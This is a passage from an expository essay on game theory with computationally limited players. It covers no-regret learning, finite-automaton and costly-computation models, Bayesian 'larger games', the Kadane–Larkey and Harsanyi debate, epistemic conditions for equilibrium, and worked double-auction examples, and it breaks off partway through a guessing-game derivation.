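An algorithm's worst case can be very far from its performance in practice. In November 2026 OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which ended hopes that the traditional simplex method, a standard tool of optimisation, always runs in polynomial time. Huiberts considers the practical relevance limited in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. The smallest example in the proof has about 10^(10^19) dimensions, and real simplex programs use tricks that the theoretical version leaves out.

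For the argument about deviating, then, the theorems support a doubt but can't tell a trader how large it should be.

### The exception for zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, a player can find an equilibrium strategy in polynomial time by linear programming, which maximises a quantity subject to constraints that are all straight-line formulas. Suppose that she chooses each of her actions i with probability p_i, and that a_ij is her payoff when the other player chooses action j. She looks for the probabilities that make the guaranteed payoff w as large as possible, subject to

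p_1 a_1j + p_2 a_2j + … ≥ w for every action j.

The player doesn't need to guess what her opponent believes, because the constraints cover everything he might do. The resulting strategy is an equilibrium strategy and guarantees her at least the value of the game, however well he plays.

Until 2026, the known polynomial-time methods for linear programming could need more arithmetic steps when the payoffs had more digits. As Huiberts explains, OpenAI's November results made the number of steps depend only on the size of the table. This settles a famous question but makes little difference to a trader, because zero-sum games were already tractable.

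Calling a zero-sum game tractable means that the time needed to find an equilibrium is manageable relative to the size of its payoff table, which may be too large to write down. Chess, for example, is zero-sum, and nobody has solved it. Halpern, Pass and Reichman (2018), in *On the Non-Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players*, note that finding an equilibrium can take exponential time when a short formula describes a zero-sum game with a huge table. The exception for zero-sum games doesn't cover double auctions anyway, because a trade can benefit both sides.

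### Can traders learn what they cannot compute?

Defenders of equilibrium can reply that traders don't have to compute it, because they can reach it through practice. The strength of this defence depends on what behaviour such learning produces.

The best-studied kind is no-regret learning. A player's regret is how much more she would have earned per round, on average, if she had played the single best action in every round while the others played exactly as they did. A learning rule is "no-regret" if her regret shrinks to zero or below as play continues. Some of these rules require a player to know only which actions she has and what she earned in each round, without seeing the payoff table or the other players' moves.

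In two-player constant-sum games, which include zero-sum games, the frequencies with which players use their actions approach a Nash equilibrium if both have no regret. Ben-Sasson and colleagues point out that this happens at a reasonable speed. They also showed that it still holds when each strategy has its own cost, such as the price of a program. If each player paid that cost to the opponent instead of to a supplier, the game would be constant-sum again, and no one's best reply would change, because what a player receives from the opponent doesn't depend on her own choice.

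For games in general, Ben-Sasson and colleagues knew of no dynamics with the same property, and called this a frustrating hole in the theory. No-regret learning does approach a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a pattern of joint play in which no player could do better by ignoring the pattern and always using one fixed action. Every Nash equilibrium has this property, but so do many other patterns.

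In a repeated double auction, for example, suppose the buyer's value is 0.9 and the seller's cost is 0.1 every day, and both have fallen into the habit of naming 0.4 on odd days and 0.6 on even days. The buyer earns 0.4 a day on average. He would have earned 0.35 by bidding 0.6 every day, and 0.25 by bidding 0.4 every day, since he would have missed every second trade. No other fixed bid would have done better. The same is true of the seller by symmetry, so neither trader has any regret.

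Each day's pair of offers is an equilibrium, but the frequencies with which the traders make those offers do not form one. If the two traders kept the same frequencies and chose independently, they would fail to trade a quarter of the time, and the buyer would do better by always bidding 0.6. Their success depends on changing their offers in the same pattern, which a newcomer would have to discover by watching them.

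Computational complexity also limits what any learning process can do. If simple learners always reached an approximate Nash equilibrium in a modest number of rounds, simulating them would be a fast way to solve a PPAD-complete problem. If no fast method exists, then in some games the learners must either take extremely long to reach an approximate equilibrium or settle on something else.

The defence is much stronger in some markets. According to *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Symmetric First-Price Auctions*, Ahunbay and Bichler showed in 2025 that standard first-price auctions have a unique Bayesian coarse correlated equilibrium. No-regret bidders in those auctions can therefore converge only to the Bayes-Nash equilibrium. That result cannot extend to the sealed-bid double auction, which has many equilibria. Even where learning leads to equilibrium, it takes time, and a trader who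 meets a beginner is not yet facing an equilibrium strategy.

### Players as finite machines

Another approach is to make the limit on computation part of the game and look for an equilibrium among the limited players. The oldest models of this kind use finite automata. An automaton has a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies an action, and the opponent's action determines the next state. Tit for tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move, needs only two states.

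Abraham Neyman (1985) studied the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma when it is played by automata with a limited number of states. Without that limit, both players defect in the last round because nothing comes after it, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. But a player has to count rounds to defect only in the last one. To cooperate for 99 rounds against a cooperative partner and defect in the 100th, an automaton needs 100 states. With fewer, it must return to an earlier state by the 100th round, and from then on it repeats its earlier moves. Players who can't count that far may therefore be able to cooperate in equilibrium.

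Ariel Rubinstein (1986) instead let players use automata of any size, but assumed that among automata with equal payoffs they preferred the smallest. This changes the analysis a great deal, even though it seems a milder restriction. In a repeated game, players often deter each other from defecting by threatening punishment. If nobody ever defects, the states that carry out the punishment are never used, so a player who prefers small automata removes them. The other player can then defect without being punished. Dilip Abreu and Rubinstein later showed that the set of equilibrium payoffs can be much smaller under this assumption than in the ordinary repeated game.

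Hernández and Solan changed the assumptions again by subtracting a small amount from a player's payoff for each state in the player's automaton, and by allowing players to randomise over automata. As that amount approached zero, almost every payoff pair that the ordinary theory permits could again be reached in equilibrium. In their equilibrium, the players first carry out their punishments once, to show that they can. They then make a long sequence of agreed moves, and finally settle into a pattern that gives the intended payoffs. Hernández and Solan compare this to two strangers who exchange threats, make small talk and then get down to business.

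The three models all describe players with limited memory but predict different behavior. The theory can't predict what a trader with a small memory will do unless we also know whether that memory is fixed, is free to use, or reduces the trader's payoff.

### Paying to compute

In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) replaced automata with Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. In their "machine games," each player chooses a program, and the payoff depends on both the actions and the resources that the programs use. Their first example has one player, who sees a large odd number and is asked whether it is prime. She gets $2 for a right answer, loses $1,000 for a wrong one, and gets $1 if she declines to answer. She should always work out the answer if computation is free, but decline if it costs more than a dollar.

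The same idea explains cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with much simpler machines than Neyman's equilibria require. In Halpern and Pass's version, defecting against a cooperator earns 5 instead of 3. A player who faces tit for tat would gain 2 by defecting in the last round, but she needs memory to know when that round has come. If each round's payoff counts for 5 percent less than the one before, a gain of 2 in round 100 is worth only about 0.01 at the start. She will therefore play tit for tat as well if using the extra memory lowers her payoff by even slightly more than that.

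Halpern and Pass acknowledge two weaknesses in their model. They don't penalise players for working out which program is best, and assume that players already know this from experience or analysis. This leaves out the task that a bounded trader is most likely to find difficult. They also concede that the right choice of penalties can explain almost any behaviour, since one can always say that the penalty for switching to something better was too high. They reply that people do keep to strategies they know to be imperfect because changing is a nuisance. That is fair, but the model makes predictions only if there is independent evidence about the penalties.

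In *Costly Valuation Computation in Auctions*, Larson and Sandholm applied costly computation to bidders who have to calculate what the object is worth to them. For instance, a haulage firm bidding for a delivery contract has to plan a route before it knows its costs. The firm can also plan its rival's route to estimate the rival's bid. Larson and Sandholm call this strong strategic computation, and they showed that it can happen in equilibrium even in an English auction, where the price rises until one bidder is left.

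This is surprising because a bidder who knows her own value can ignore her rivals in an English auction and stay in until the price reaches that value. A small example, built like the one in their proof, shows how this changes when she must pay to learn her value. A bidder's value is either 0 or 50, with equal probability, and she must pay 2 to find out which. Her rival's value is 20 with probability 0.3 and 60 with probability 0.7. The rival knows this value, and the bidder can pay 1 to calculate it.

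Her best strategy is to calculate her rival's value first. If it is 60, which happens 70 percent of the time, she can drop out without paying to calculate her own. She then expects to earn 2.9 overall. If she calculates her own value first, she wins only when it is 50 and the rival's is 20. That happens 15 percent of the time and gains her 30, so after the cost of 2 she expects 2.5. Bidding up to 20 without calculating anything earns her 1.5 on average.

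Which values bidders compute depends on how their computation is limited. Larson and Sandholm compared costly computation with computation that is free until a deadline. With a deadline, bidders in English auctions and in single-item second-price auctions compute only their own values. With a price per step, they may also compute their rivals' values. In first-price auctions, they may compute their rivals' values under either limit. Bidders who pay per step could compute without limit if they were willing to pay, but the unlimited trader of the argument computes for free, so she would calculate her own value and her rivals' before the auction began.

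### How a limit can help the limited player

The player with more computing power does not always come out ahead, as Itzhak Gilboa and Dov Samet showed in a 1989 paper subtitled "The tyranny of the weak". They studied a repeated game between a player with unlimited computing power and one who must use a finite automaton. They assumed that the automaton can get from any of its states to any other, so that no early move does permanent damage.

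The unlimited player then has a strategy that is best against every such automaton. She experiments until she has worked out how the automaton behaves, and plays the best reply from then on. Experimenting doesn't lower her payoff, because only the long-run average counts. But the limited player can foresee this and choose an automaton whose best reply suits him, relying on her to find it.

Suppose that a buyer with value 0.9 and a seller with cost 0.2 meet every day, and that the seller uses a program that can only ask 0.7. Refusing to trade for a while might lead a flexible seller to lower her price, but it can't change this program's ask, so the buyer's best reply is to bid 0.7. He then earns 0.2 a day and the seller earns 0.5. If both used the linear equilibrium strategies, they would trade at about 0.53, with the buyer earning 0.37 and the seller 0.33. The buyer is right to deviate from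 his equilibrium bid of 0.683, because it is below the program's ask and would result in no trade, but he still earns less than he would with a more capable seller.

The seller has this advantage only if the buyer believes the seller can't change her program, so a seller who can change it has a reason to pretend she can't. Both sides must also have something to gain from agreement. Gilboa and Samet showed that in zero-sum games, the unlimited player can hold any such automaton down to the payoff the automaton could have guaranteed itself.

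Costs can reverse an advantage too. Ben-Sasson and colleagues imagine two players who each buy a chess program to compete for $100,000. Both can choose program A, which costs $10,000, or program B, which is better and costs $50,000. White has the edge when both use the same program. Switching from A to B raises White's chance of winning by 38 percentage points and Black's by 42, whichever program the opponent has. The extra $40,000 is therefore worth paying for Black but not for White. Black wins 87 percent of the games and makes $37,000 on average, while White makes $3,000, even though both have the same access to computing power.

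### Games where limited players have no equilibrium

Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium only if players can randomise freely, and players with limited computation may not be able to. Halpern and Pass illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors. In the ordinary game, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each action with probability 1/3. If a player's payoff is reduced by 1 for using a program that always makes the same choice and by 2 for using one that randomises, the game has no equilibrium.

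A player who randomises could do at least as well by always playing a single best reply to her opponent, and she would also avoid the penalty of 1 for randomising. So neither player randomises in equilibrium. But if both make a fixed choice, at least one of them could win by changing it, so the game has no equilibrium.

A player may be unable to follow the equilibrium strategy exactly even when randomising itself carries no penalty. Suppose that she randomises by tossing a fair coin and is penalised only for computation beyond the first 10,000 steps. After any fixed number of tosses T, every probability she can produce is a multiple of 1/2^T, so she can't produce the 1/3 that the equilibrium strategy requires, even though she knows the strategy. She can come extremely close in this version, and Halpern and Pass note that there is an approximate equilibrium in which nobody has much to gain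 by switching.

Halpern and colleagues found a game where approximation doesn't help. Two players receive a list of increasingly difficult puzzles, and the one who solves more of them wins. Each may use any program that runs in polynomial time. Assuming that some functions are easy to compute and very hard to reverse, there are always harder puzzles that a somewhat slower program would solve. Every program loses to another permitted program, so no best reply exists. Halpern and colleagues call this a computational arms race and compare it to Bitcoin mining, where miners keep buying faster machines. They also constructed a game that has no equilibrium when players are limited to a fixed number of computational steps. The players first play matching pennies, where each needs to be unpredictable, and whoever has more steps left over gets a bonus. Since tossing a coin uses up steps, the bonus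 works much like a penalty for randomising.

*Will AI Trade?*, by Li and Deng, measures computing power by the length of the pattern a player can repeat. Each player commits at the start to an endless sequence of actions, and the payoff is the long-run average. A player with power 3 must use a sequence that repeats every three rounds, such as heads, tails, tails. Li and Deng consider what happens as both players' powers grow without limit while the relative difference between them shrinks to zero. They prove that the players can approach an equilibrium in every finite two-player game exactly when their powers always differ slightly.

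In matching pennies, the first player wins 1 when the coins match. Suppose she repeats heads-tails and the second player repeats heads-tails-tails. Over six rounds, each action in the first pattern meets each action in the second exactly once. Neither player can synchronize with the other, so each in effect faces an opponent who shows heads at random with a fixed frequency. The first player wins half the time. Her best alternative is to always show tails, which wins two thirds of the time, a gain of 1/6. Longer patterns can bring the frequencies closer to equilibrium, which shrinks the possible gain towards zero.

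If both patterns have the same length, they line up, so a player who wins no more than half the rounds could switch to a pattern that wins every round. The possible gain is therefore never below 1/2. If players may also use patterns shorter than their power allows, different powers no longer help, because whoever has the longer pattern can switch to the length of the other's and win every round. Li and Deng show that someone can then always gain at least 1/3.

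These results depend heavily on a ban on randomising. Suppose each player may toss one private coin before the game, and then show heads for ever or tails for ever. Each wins with probability 1/2 whatever the other does, so neither can gain by changing. The coin tosses therefore restore the equilibrium, whether the players' powers are equal or unequal, and whether or not they may use short patterns. Li and Deng argue that a machine with finite memory can only produce sequences that eventually repeat. That is true of a machine without outside randomness, but a real trading program can easily get a few random bits.

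Li and Deng's interpretation is even more doubtful. They treat an equilibrium as a state with no trade, and a failure to reach one as a kind of trade, because the players keep wanting to change their strategies. They take the idea from Milgrom and Stokey's no-trade theorem, which says that rational traders with a common prior will not trade purely because they have different information. In that setting, a rational buyer treats any offer to sell as a warning. The theorem doesn't apply when an object is worth more to the buyer than to the seller. In the linear equilibrium of the sealed-bid auction, the two sides trade in 28 percent of cases, and neither wants to change strategy.

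The absence of equilibrium also does not produce a trade. Neither player in matching pennies owns anything that the other wants to buy, and regretting her pattern does not give a player someone to trade with. Both players fix their sequences at the start and never revise them, so the model contains no "persistent strategic adjustments". Li and Deng prove that small differences in computing power can decide whether predictable players have a stable pair of strategies. A trader in such a game might have no equilibrium to play, and would then have to choose a strategy based on a belief about what the other player will do.

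## The objection that the deviator is in equilibrium after all

A defender of equilibrium can accept that computation is hard and still deny that a buyer with unlimited computing power deviates. The buyer doesn't know whether the seller can solve the auction, so the defender treats the seller's ability as part of her type, writes down a larger Bayesian game, and looks for the buyer's equilibrium strategy there. On this view, the buyer deviates only from the equilibrium of a smaller game, which isn't the one the traders are playing.

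### Building the larger game

For example, the buyer may think that the seller asks her cost with probability p. In the original auction, the seller's type was just her cost, c. In the larger game, it also includes whether she is a cost-asker, who asks c whatever the buyer does, or an able seller, who chooses her best ask. She is a cost-asker with probability p, independently of her cost. The prior over both parts of her type is common knowledge, so an able seller knows what the buyer suspects.

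In the earlier bidding example, the able seller kept asking 2c/3 + 1/4 because she did not know about the suspicion. Now she responds to it. If p is 1/2, a suspicious buyer with a high value bids 2v/3 + 0.05, which lowers the highest bid from 0.75 to about 0.717. The able seller's best ask is 2c/3 plus a third of the highest bid, so it falls to about 2c/3 + 0.239. Her lower asks lead the buyer to shave his bid a little more, and so on. The adjustments shrink quickly, and for any p the algebra settles at

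buyer's bid = 2v/3 + (1 − p)/(12 − 3p),

able seller's ask = 2c/3 + (3 − p)/(12 − 3p).

When p is 1/2, a buyer with value 0.9 bids 0.648. He would have bid 0.650 if the able seller had not known of his suspicion.

Adding even one simple kind of seller makes these straight-line formulas break down at low prices. With p at 1/2, a buyer whose value is just under 0.313 does best to ignore able sellers and bid two thirds of his value, about 0.209. A buyer whose value is just over 0.313 bids about 0.257. Nobody bids between these amounts, yet under the formula an able seller with zero cost asks 0.238. She could ask 0.256 without losing a single trade. If she does, buyers with low values have to reconsider their bids, and a full solution would have to find bids and asks that are best responses to each other.

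Except at low prices, the defender has a point. The buyer's bid is now a best reply to an able seller who is replying to him, and it is almost the same bid he chose on his own.

### Kadane and Larkey against Harsanyi

The disagreement over whether a player needs such a game goes back to an exchange in the journal *Management Science*. Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, treated probabilities in games as one person's degrees of belief. On this view, a player should assign probabilities to the other players' moves and choose the action with the highest expected utility. Levi (1997), in *Prediction, deliberation, and correlated equilibrium*, summarises their position as follows. Whether the others are rational is an empirical question, like what they want, and a player should use all the available evidence about how they behave. No principle of rationality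 requires one rational player to believe that another is rational, so players can meet every requirement of rationality without reaching a Nash equilibrium.

Kadane and Larkey concluded that some standard distinctions, such as that between zero-sum and variable-sum games, matter less than game theorists suppose, and that the distinction between single and repeated play matters more. On their view, a player's task is the same whether or not the players' interests conflict, but repeated play provides evidence about the opponent.

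Spohn took the same view in *How to Make Sense of Game Theory*. He treated other people's actions as part of the state of the world, like the weather, so a player only has to assign probabilities to them and maximise expected utility.

Harsanyi replied in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* that game theory's solution concepts describe rational action when all players expect each other to act rationally, and that rejecting these concepts discards the information that the players are rational and expect each other to be. Kadane and Larkey had suggested using cognitive psychology to find out where players' subjective probabilities come from. Harsanyi said the theory should instead investigate "how to choose these subjective probabilities in a rational manner" (quoted in Larrouy and Lecouteux, 2017, *Mindreading and Endogenous Beliefs in Games*). He also thought game theory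 could guide a player's expectations when the others were less than fully rational.

Harsanyi's complaint that the buyer throws away information is fair if the buyer has that information, but a buyer who doubts that the seller can solve the auction doesn't have it. Harsanyi's more modest claim, that theory can guide expectations, fits the worked example well. The buyer used equilibrium theory to predict the able seller's behavior, but his prediction for the seller who asks his cost came from another source.

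Kadane and Larkey's position also faces a technical difficulty. Someone's probability for an event is usually defined by how they would bet on it, but a bet on an opponent's move can change the game. Aumann and Drèze (2005), in *Assessing Strategic Risk*, give the example of two players who each get 7 if they coordinate on one pair of actions, 1 if they coordinate on another, and 0 otherwise. The obvious choice is to coordinate on the pair that pays 7. But if each player also wins a side bet of 8 when the other chooses the action from the poorer pair, that pair pays 9 each, and the choice is no longer obvious.

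Aumann and Drèze avoid this problem by asking a player to compare only the strategies she actually has, the possible outcomes, and lotteries over the two. If her preferences satisfy the standard axioms and she prefers any option that does better against every move by the opponent, she acts as if she had probabilities for those moves and maximised expected utility. The result does not require the opponent to play well. A trader can therefore hold coherent probabilities about a bounded opponent, as Kadane and Larkey needed, though the result does not determine what those probabilities should be.

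### What follows from rationality alone

Suppose the buyer does have Harsanyi's information. In 1984, Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently showed what he could infer from it. Under their concept, rationalizability, one first removes every strategy that is not a best reply to any belief. One then removes every strategy that is a best reply only to beliefs that give weight to strategies already removed, and repeats this step until no more can be removed. The remaining strategies are those a player might choose if it is common knowledge that everyone is rational.

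In the two-person auction, rationalizability rules out very little, because every equilibrium strategy is rationalizable, including those of the fixed-price equilibria. A buyer with value 0.9 can therefore justify any bid from 0 to 0.9. For example, he may bid 0.60 because he believes that the seller will insist on that price, and that she will do so because she expects him to offer it.

Even a seller who asks her cost could be rational. If she is certain that the buyer will bid 0, no ask can earn her a profit, so her cost is as good an ask as any. The buyer could rationally bid 0 if he is certain that she will ask 1. These beliefs are odd, but they contain no error of reasoning.

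Harsanyi's information therefore leaves the buyer's beliefs almost unconstrained here. Liu and Xiong (2017) reach a similar conclusion in *On the Decision-Theoretic Account of Game Theory with Subjective Probabilities*. They think Harsanyi's argument works in games where the payoffs lead rational players to similar beliefs, as when eliminating bad strategies leaves only one outcome, but they point out that many economically important games have numerous equilibria.

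Adding a common prior narrows what a player can rationally expect in some games. Aumann and Drèze (2008) show in *Rational Expectations in Games* that with common knowledge of rationality and a common prior, a player in a two-person zero-sum game can rationally expect only the value of the game. In games that are not zero-sum, such as the double auction, the same assumptions can allow a range of rational expectations.

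### What equilibrium needs in addition

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, worked out what players would have to know for their beliefs to form an equilibrium. They count a player as knowing something if she gives it probability 1, and something as mutually known if every player knows it. Mutual knowledge is much weaker than common knowledge.

In the simplest case, each player is rational, knows her own payoffs, and knows what the others will do. Their choices form a Nash equilibrium because each is a best reply to the rest. The players need not believe that anyone else is rational. In one of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples, a player is certain of her opponent's action and thinks there is a probability of 1/2 that he chose it irrationally, but she still plays her part of the equilibrium. Doubts about an opponent's competence therefore matter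 only if they lead to doubts about his actions.

Usually players are unsure what the others will do. Aumann and Brandenburger call a player's probabilities for the others' actions a conjecture. With two players, the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if three things are mutually known:

- both players' payoff functions,
- that both players are rational,
- both players' conjectures.

Here the buyer's conjecture about the seller serves as her randomised strategy, and her conjecture about him serves as his. These strategies form an equilibrium because each is a best reply to the other. The buyer knows the seller's conjecture and payoffs, and knows that she is rational, so every action he thinks she might take must be a best reply to her conjecture. The same reasoning applies to the seller's conjecture about the buyer.

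With three or more players, the payoff functions and everyone's rationality must again be mutually known, but the conjectures must be common knowledge. The players must also have a common prior, so that their probabilities differ only because they have received different information. All the other players then hold the same conjecture about any given player, and those shared conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

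Another of their examples shows why the common prior matters. Two players each show heads or tails on a coin. A third can take a guaranteed payoff of 2 or a bet that pays 3 if the coins match and nothing otherwise. If the coins are fair and independent, the bet is worth 1.5 and he should refuse it. But if he thinks that each coin is fair and that they will match three times in four, the bet is worth 2.25 to him, so he takes it. All this can be common knowledge among three rational players without being an equilibrium, because the other two do not share his view of how the coins are related. A trader who suspects that two rivals run the same software could disagree with the rest of the market in the same way.

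All these conditions are sufficient and none is necessary. Players can also stumble into an equilibrium by accident or arrive at it through practice.

Aumann and Brandenburger's theorems cover games with finitely many actions. The auction qualifies if values, costs and prices come in whole cents and each complete bidding rule counts as one action. Which condition the buyer's suspicion breaks then depends on why he expects the seller to ask her cost:

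- If he thinks she may be unable to work out anything better, he does not know that she is rational.
- If he thinks she may dislike overstating her cost, he does not know her payoffs.
- If she is able but unaware of his suspicion, she does not know his conjecture.

In the first case, the conjectures can fail to form an equilibrium even when the seller is rational and each side knows the other's conjecture. The buyer assigns probability 1/2 to the seller asking her cost, but asking her cost is not a best reply to the bids she expects from him. His conjecture about her therefore can't be an equilibrium strategy in the original auction.

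The larger game deals with the third case by making the suspicion common knowledge, which may be realistic in some markets. Aumann and Brandenburger imagine a car buyer who knows what statistics the salesman has about how customers bargain, and so knows what he expects of her. They add that he may not know that she knows this, in which case his expectations are mutually known but not common knowledge.

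### What has to go into the larger game

In the larger game, the modeller handles the first two cases by describing the bounded seller as a type. In Harsanyi's framework, a type determines a player's payoffs, and the modeller then works out the player's action. The seller who asks her cost does not fit this directly, because the real seller wants profit but pursues it badly. The modeller can pretend that she suffers a large penalty for asking anything else, or can simply stipulate her ask.

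To build the larger game, the modeller must already know what the seller does. Equilibrium analysis did not predict that a seller who can't solve the auction would ask her cost. If she always asked 0.7 instead, the modeller would have to build a different game. How such a seller behaves is the empirical question that Kadane and Larkey said each player must answer, and the modeller does not answer it by writing her behaviour into the prior.

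Bounded players may also have beliefs that no common prior can produce. Kwon, in *Behavioral Players in a Game*, argues that a game with both behavioural and fully rational players requires players to have different priors, and that private information cannot explain the difference. For example, a seller might be certain, wrongly, that the price always equals the buyer's bid. She would then believe that her ask has no effect on the price and that asking her cost is her best choice. The buyer knows the true rule and thinks that such a seller may exist. A shared prior would have to give positive probability to her type under the true rule, and then she could not be certain of the false one. Kwon concludes that such games need modified definitions of equilibrium.

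Even without such mistakes, the common prior is a demanding assumption. In the larger game, the able seller knows the buyer's value of p. If she is unsure whether it is 1/2 or 1/10, his type must include his suspicion, and hers must include her beliefs about it. *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, a survey, points out that the reasons for assuming a commonly known model do not justify assuming that the players began with a prior over everything in it. *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* offers one way to justify a common prior. If the players reveal their probabilities by accepting gambles, and no outsider can combine those gambles into a sure profit, their beliefs must be consistent with a common prior. This is a good argument for traders who bet openly on each other's types, but the buyer and seller in a sealed-bid auction never do so.

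An unlimited buyer can solve the larger game however hard it is, but the able seller has to solve it too. She solved the original auction with a page of algebra, but the gap at low prices may make the larger one too hard for her. The buyer should then allow for a third kind of seller, who can solve the original auction but not the larger one. Adding that seller makes the game larger again, and it may then be too hard for sellers who could solve the previous one. The modeller can stop at any point by specifying what the remaining sellers do, but has to justify that choice with evidence about sellers.

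### How much a larger game can predict

A modeller who may add any types at all can explain almost any behaviour. In 1986, Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin showed that in repeated games, a small probability of a suitably chosen irrational type can support almost any payoffs that give each player more than the others could hold them down to.

In *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (2007), Weinstein and Yildiz proved a similar result for games played once. They illustrated it with Ariel Rubinstein's e-mail game, in which two players each choose whether to attack. If both attack, each gets θ. A player who attacks alone gets θ − 1, and a player who stays out gets 0. If it is common knowledge that θ is 0.4, there is one equilibrium in which both attack and another in which neither does.

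Suppose θ is equally likely to be 0.4 or −0.4, and only player 1 sees which. If it is 0.4, her computer sends player 2 a message, his computer confirms it, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1/2 chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does.

If θ is −0.4, player 1 stays out. If player 2 has received nothing, he assigns probability 2/3 to θ being −0.4 and player 1 staying out, so he stays out too. If player 1 has sent one message and had no reply, she assigns probability 2/3 to the message having been lost, in which case player 2 stays out. Attacking would earn her at most 0.4 − 2/3, which is negative, so she also stays out. The same reasoning applies after two messages or a hundred. After a hundred, both players know that θ is 0.4, know that the other knows it, and so on through about a hundred levels, yet staying out is still the only rationalizable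 choice.

If the alternative value of θ is 1.2 instead of −0.4, a player 1 who sees it does best to attack, and the same argument then leads everyone to attack, even after a hundred messages. An observer who could check only the first hundred levels of the players' beliefs could not tell the two situations apart.

Weinstein and Yildiz prove that this happens in general. For any rationalizable action in a model with finitely many types, there is another model in which the player's beliefs are almost the same up to any chosen level and that action is the only rationalizable one. So if an analyst narrows the predictions by preferring some equilibria to others, the narrower predictions may fail when the analyst is slightly wrong about the players' beliefs.

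The theorem requires the set of possible payoffs to be rich enough that every action is strictly best for some type, whatever the others do. A defender who turns bounded traders into types adds such types, since asking her cost is best for the cost-asker by construction. If the defender may also add traders attached in the same way to any other price, then in a version of the auction with prices in whole cents, for each bid from 0 to 0.9, some nearby model makes that bid the only rational one for a buyer with value 0.9. Calling him "in equilibrium after all" would then tell us almost nothing about his bid.

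This result has limits. *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty* objects that the richness condition is often more demanding than necessary, because it drops every assumption about payoffs that the players might really share. The e-mail game also gives the alternative value of θ a prior probability of 1/2, which is large for a supposedly small change. Weinstein and Yildiz accept that a different approach suits cases where the analyst knows how the types arose, and in those cases nearby models make more similar predictions. If records show that a tenth of sellers ask a price equal to their cost, a larger game that includes those sellers makes a definite prediction, though that prediction depends heavily on the records.

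Restrictions on payoffs do not always help. In *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games*, Weinstein and Yildiz later proved that in repeated games any feasible and individually rational payoffs can be the only rationalizable ones after a small change in beliefs, even if the changed types still regard the payoffs of the repeated game as common knowledge.

### Where the two sides would bid differently

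*Note—On Choosing Between Rev. Bayes and Prof. Von Neumann*, a 1983 comment on the exchange, calls the two approaches virtually first cousins but argues that their differences still matter to managers. In the auction, the buyer and the defender often disagree only about words. If both expect the same distribution of asks, they calculate the same best bid. The defender calls that bid an equilibrium strategy of the larger game, and the buyer calls it a deviation from the equilibrium that two able traders would play. Both descriptions are correct, and choosing between them doesn't change the buyer's profit.

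The two sides disagree about substance when they expect different asks. In the larger game, an able seller knows about the buyer's suspicion and responds to it. Kadane and Larkey's buyer may think that the seller is unaware of it. In this auction, assuming that the seller knows and responds lowers the bid from 0.650 to 0.648, but the difference could be larger in other games.

Harsanyi may also disagree with Kadane and Larkey about what to believe when there is no evidence. A buyer who follows Harsanyi and knows nothing about the seller would presume that she is rational. If he also takes the linear equilibrium to be the one in use, he bids 0.683 when his value is 0.9. Kadane and Larkey give him no such starting point. He may bid 0.60 if he sincerely expects her to ask a price equal to her cost, and they could criticise him only for ignoring evidence or failing to maximise expected utility.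 But a theory that accepts any belief gives little help to a buyer who doesn't know what to believe.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* distinguishes between using a solution concept to advise players and using it to predict what they will do. Kadane and Larkey complained in *The Confusion of Is and Ought in Game Theoretic Contexts* (1983) that researchers often confuse the two. For the buyer, the advice depends on the prediction, because a bid of 0.683 is good advice only if the seller's asks are close enough to the equilibrium prediction. He can test that prediction against sellers' past asks.

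## When a small doubt about others changes the best strategy

In the two-person auction, a buyer who believed there was a one in ten chance that the seller would ask for exactly her own cost could expect to gain only 0.00004 by allowing for it. In other games, a player who ignores such a doubt can lose much more. The loss depends on how far the doubt moves the best strategy and how much the player's payoff falls without that adjustment.

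### Games where doubt makes no difference

A dominant strategy does at least as well as any alternative, whatever the other players do. In a second-price auction, bidding one's true value is dominant. Suppose the object is worth 100 to a bidder and the highest rival bid is 80. She wins with any bid above 80, pays 80 and earns 20, so bids of 90, 100 and 130 are equally good, while a bid of 70 earns nothing. If the highest rival bid is 120, a bid of 100 earns nothing, and to win she would have to pay 20 more than the object is worth to her.

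In a second-price auction, a bidder's own bid affects whether she wins, but her rivals' bids set the price. If the object is worth 100 to her, bidding 100 makes her win exactly when the price is below 100. Since this bid is best whatever her rivals bid, it is also best under any beliefs about their bids, including the belief that they might be bidding at random. Doubts about her rivals can change how much she expects to earn, and so whether the auction is worth attending, but they don't change her best bid. The argument requires her to know what the object is worth to her. It fails if, for example, the object is an oil field and she could learn something from her rivals' bids about how much oil it holds.

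The same auction also has equilibria that depend on trust. If nobody's value is above 100, it is an equilibrium for one bidder to bid 1,000 and the other to bid 0. The first wins and pays nothing, and the second could win only by paying 1,000. But if the first bidder's value is 50 and the second bids 90, the first loses 40. Bidding 50 truthfully avoids that risk and never leaves the first bidder worse off than bidding 1,000.

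If the price in a double auction is always the buyer's bid, instead of the midpoint between the bid and the ask, the seller has a dominant strategy, which is to ask her cost. The buyer still has to predict her ask. If he expects her to ask her cost, and costs are uniform on 0 to 1, his best bid is half his value, but it may be different if he expects her to set her ask another way. An equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game gives weaker protection than a dominant strategy, since it guarantees a player at least the value of the game but another strategy may earn more against a particular opponent.

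### Complements: the guessing game

In 1981 Alain Ledoux asked about 4,000 readers of a French games magazine to break a tie by guessing two thirds of the average of everyone's guesses. In the usual version, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player who comes closest to the target wins a prize.

The average can't exceed 100, so the target can't exceed 66.7, and nobody has a reason to guess more than that. If nobody does, the target can't exceed 44.4, and so on down to 0, which is the only equilibrium. Each step requires more confidence in the other players. To rule out guesses above 44.4, a player must expect everyone else to have ruled out guesses above 66.7.

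Now suppose that there are many players and that a share q of them are naive and guess 50, the middle of the range. The others are unlimited and know q. If they all guess x, the average is 50q + (1 − q)x, and x has to be two thirds of it:

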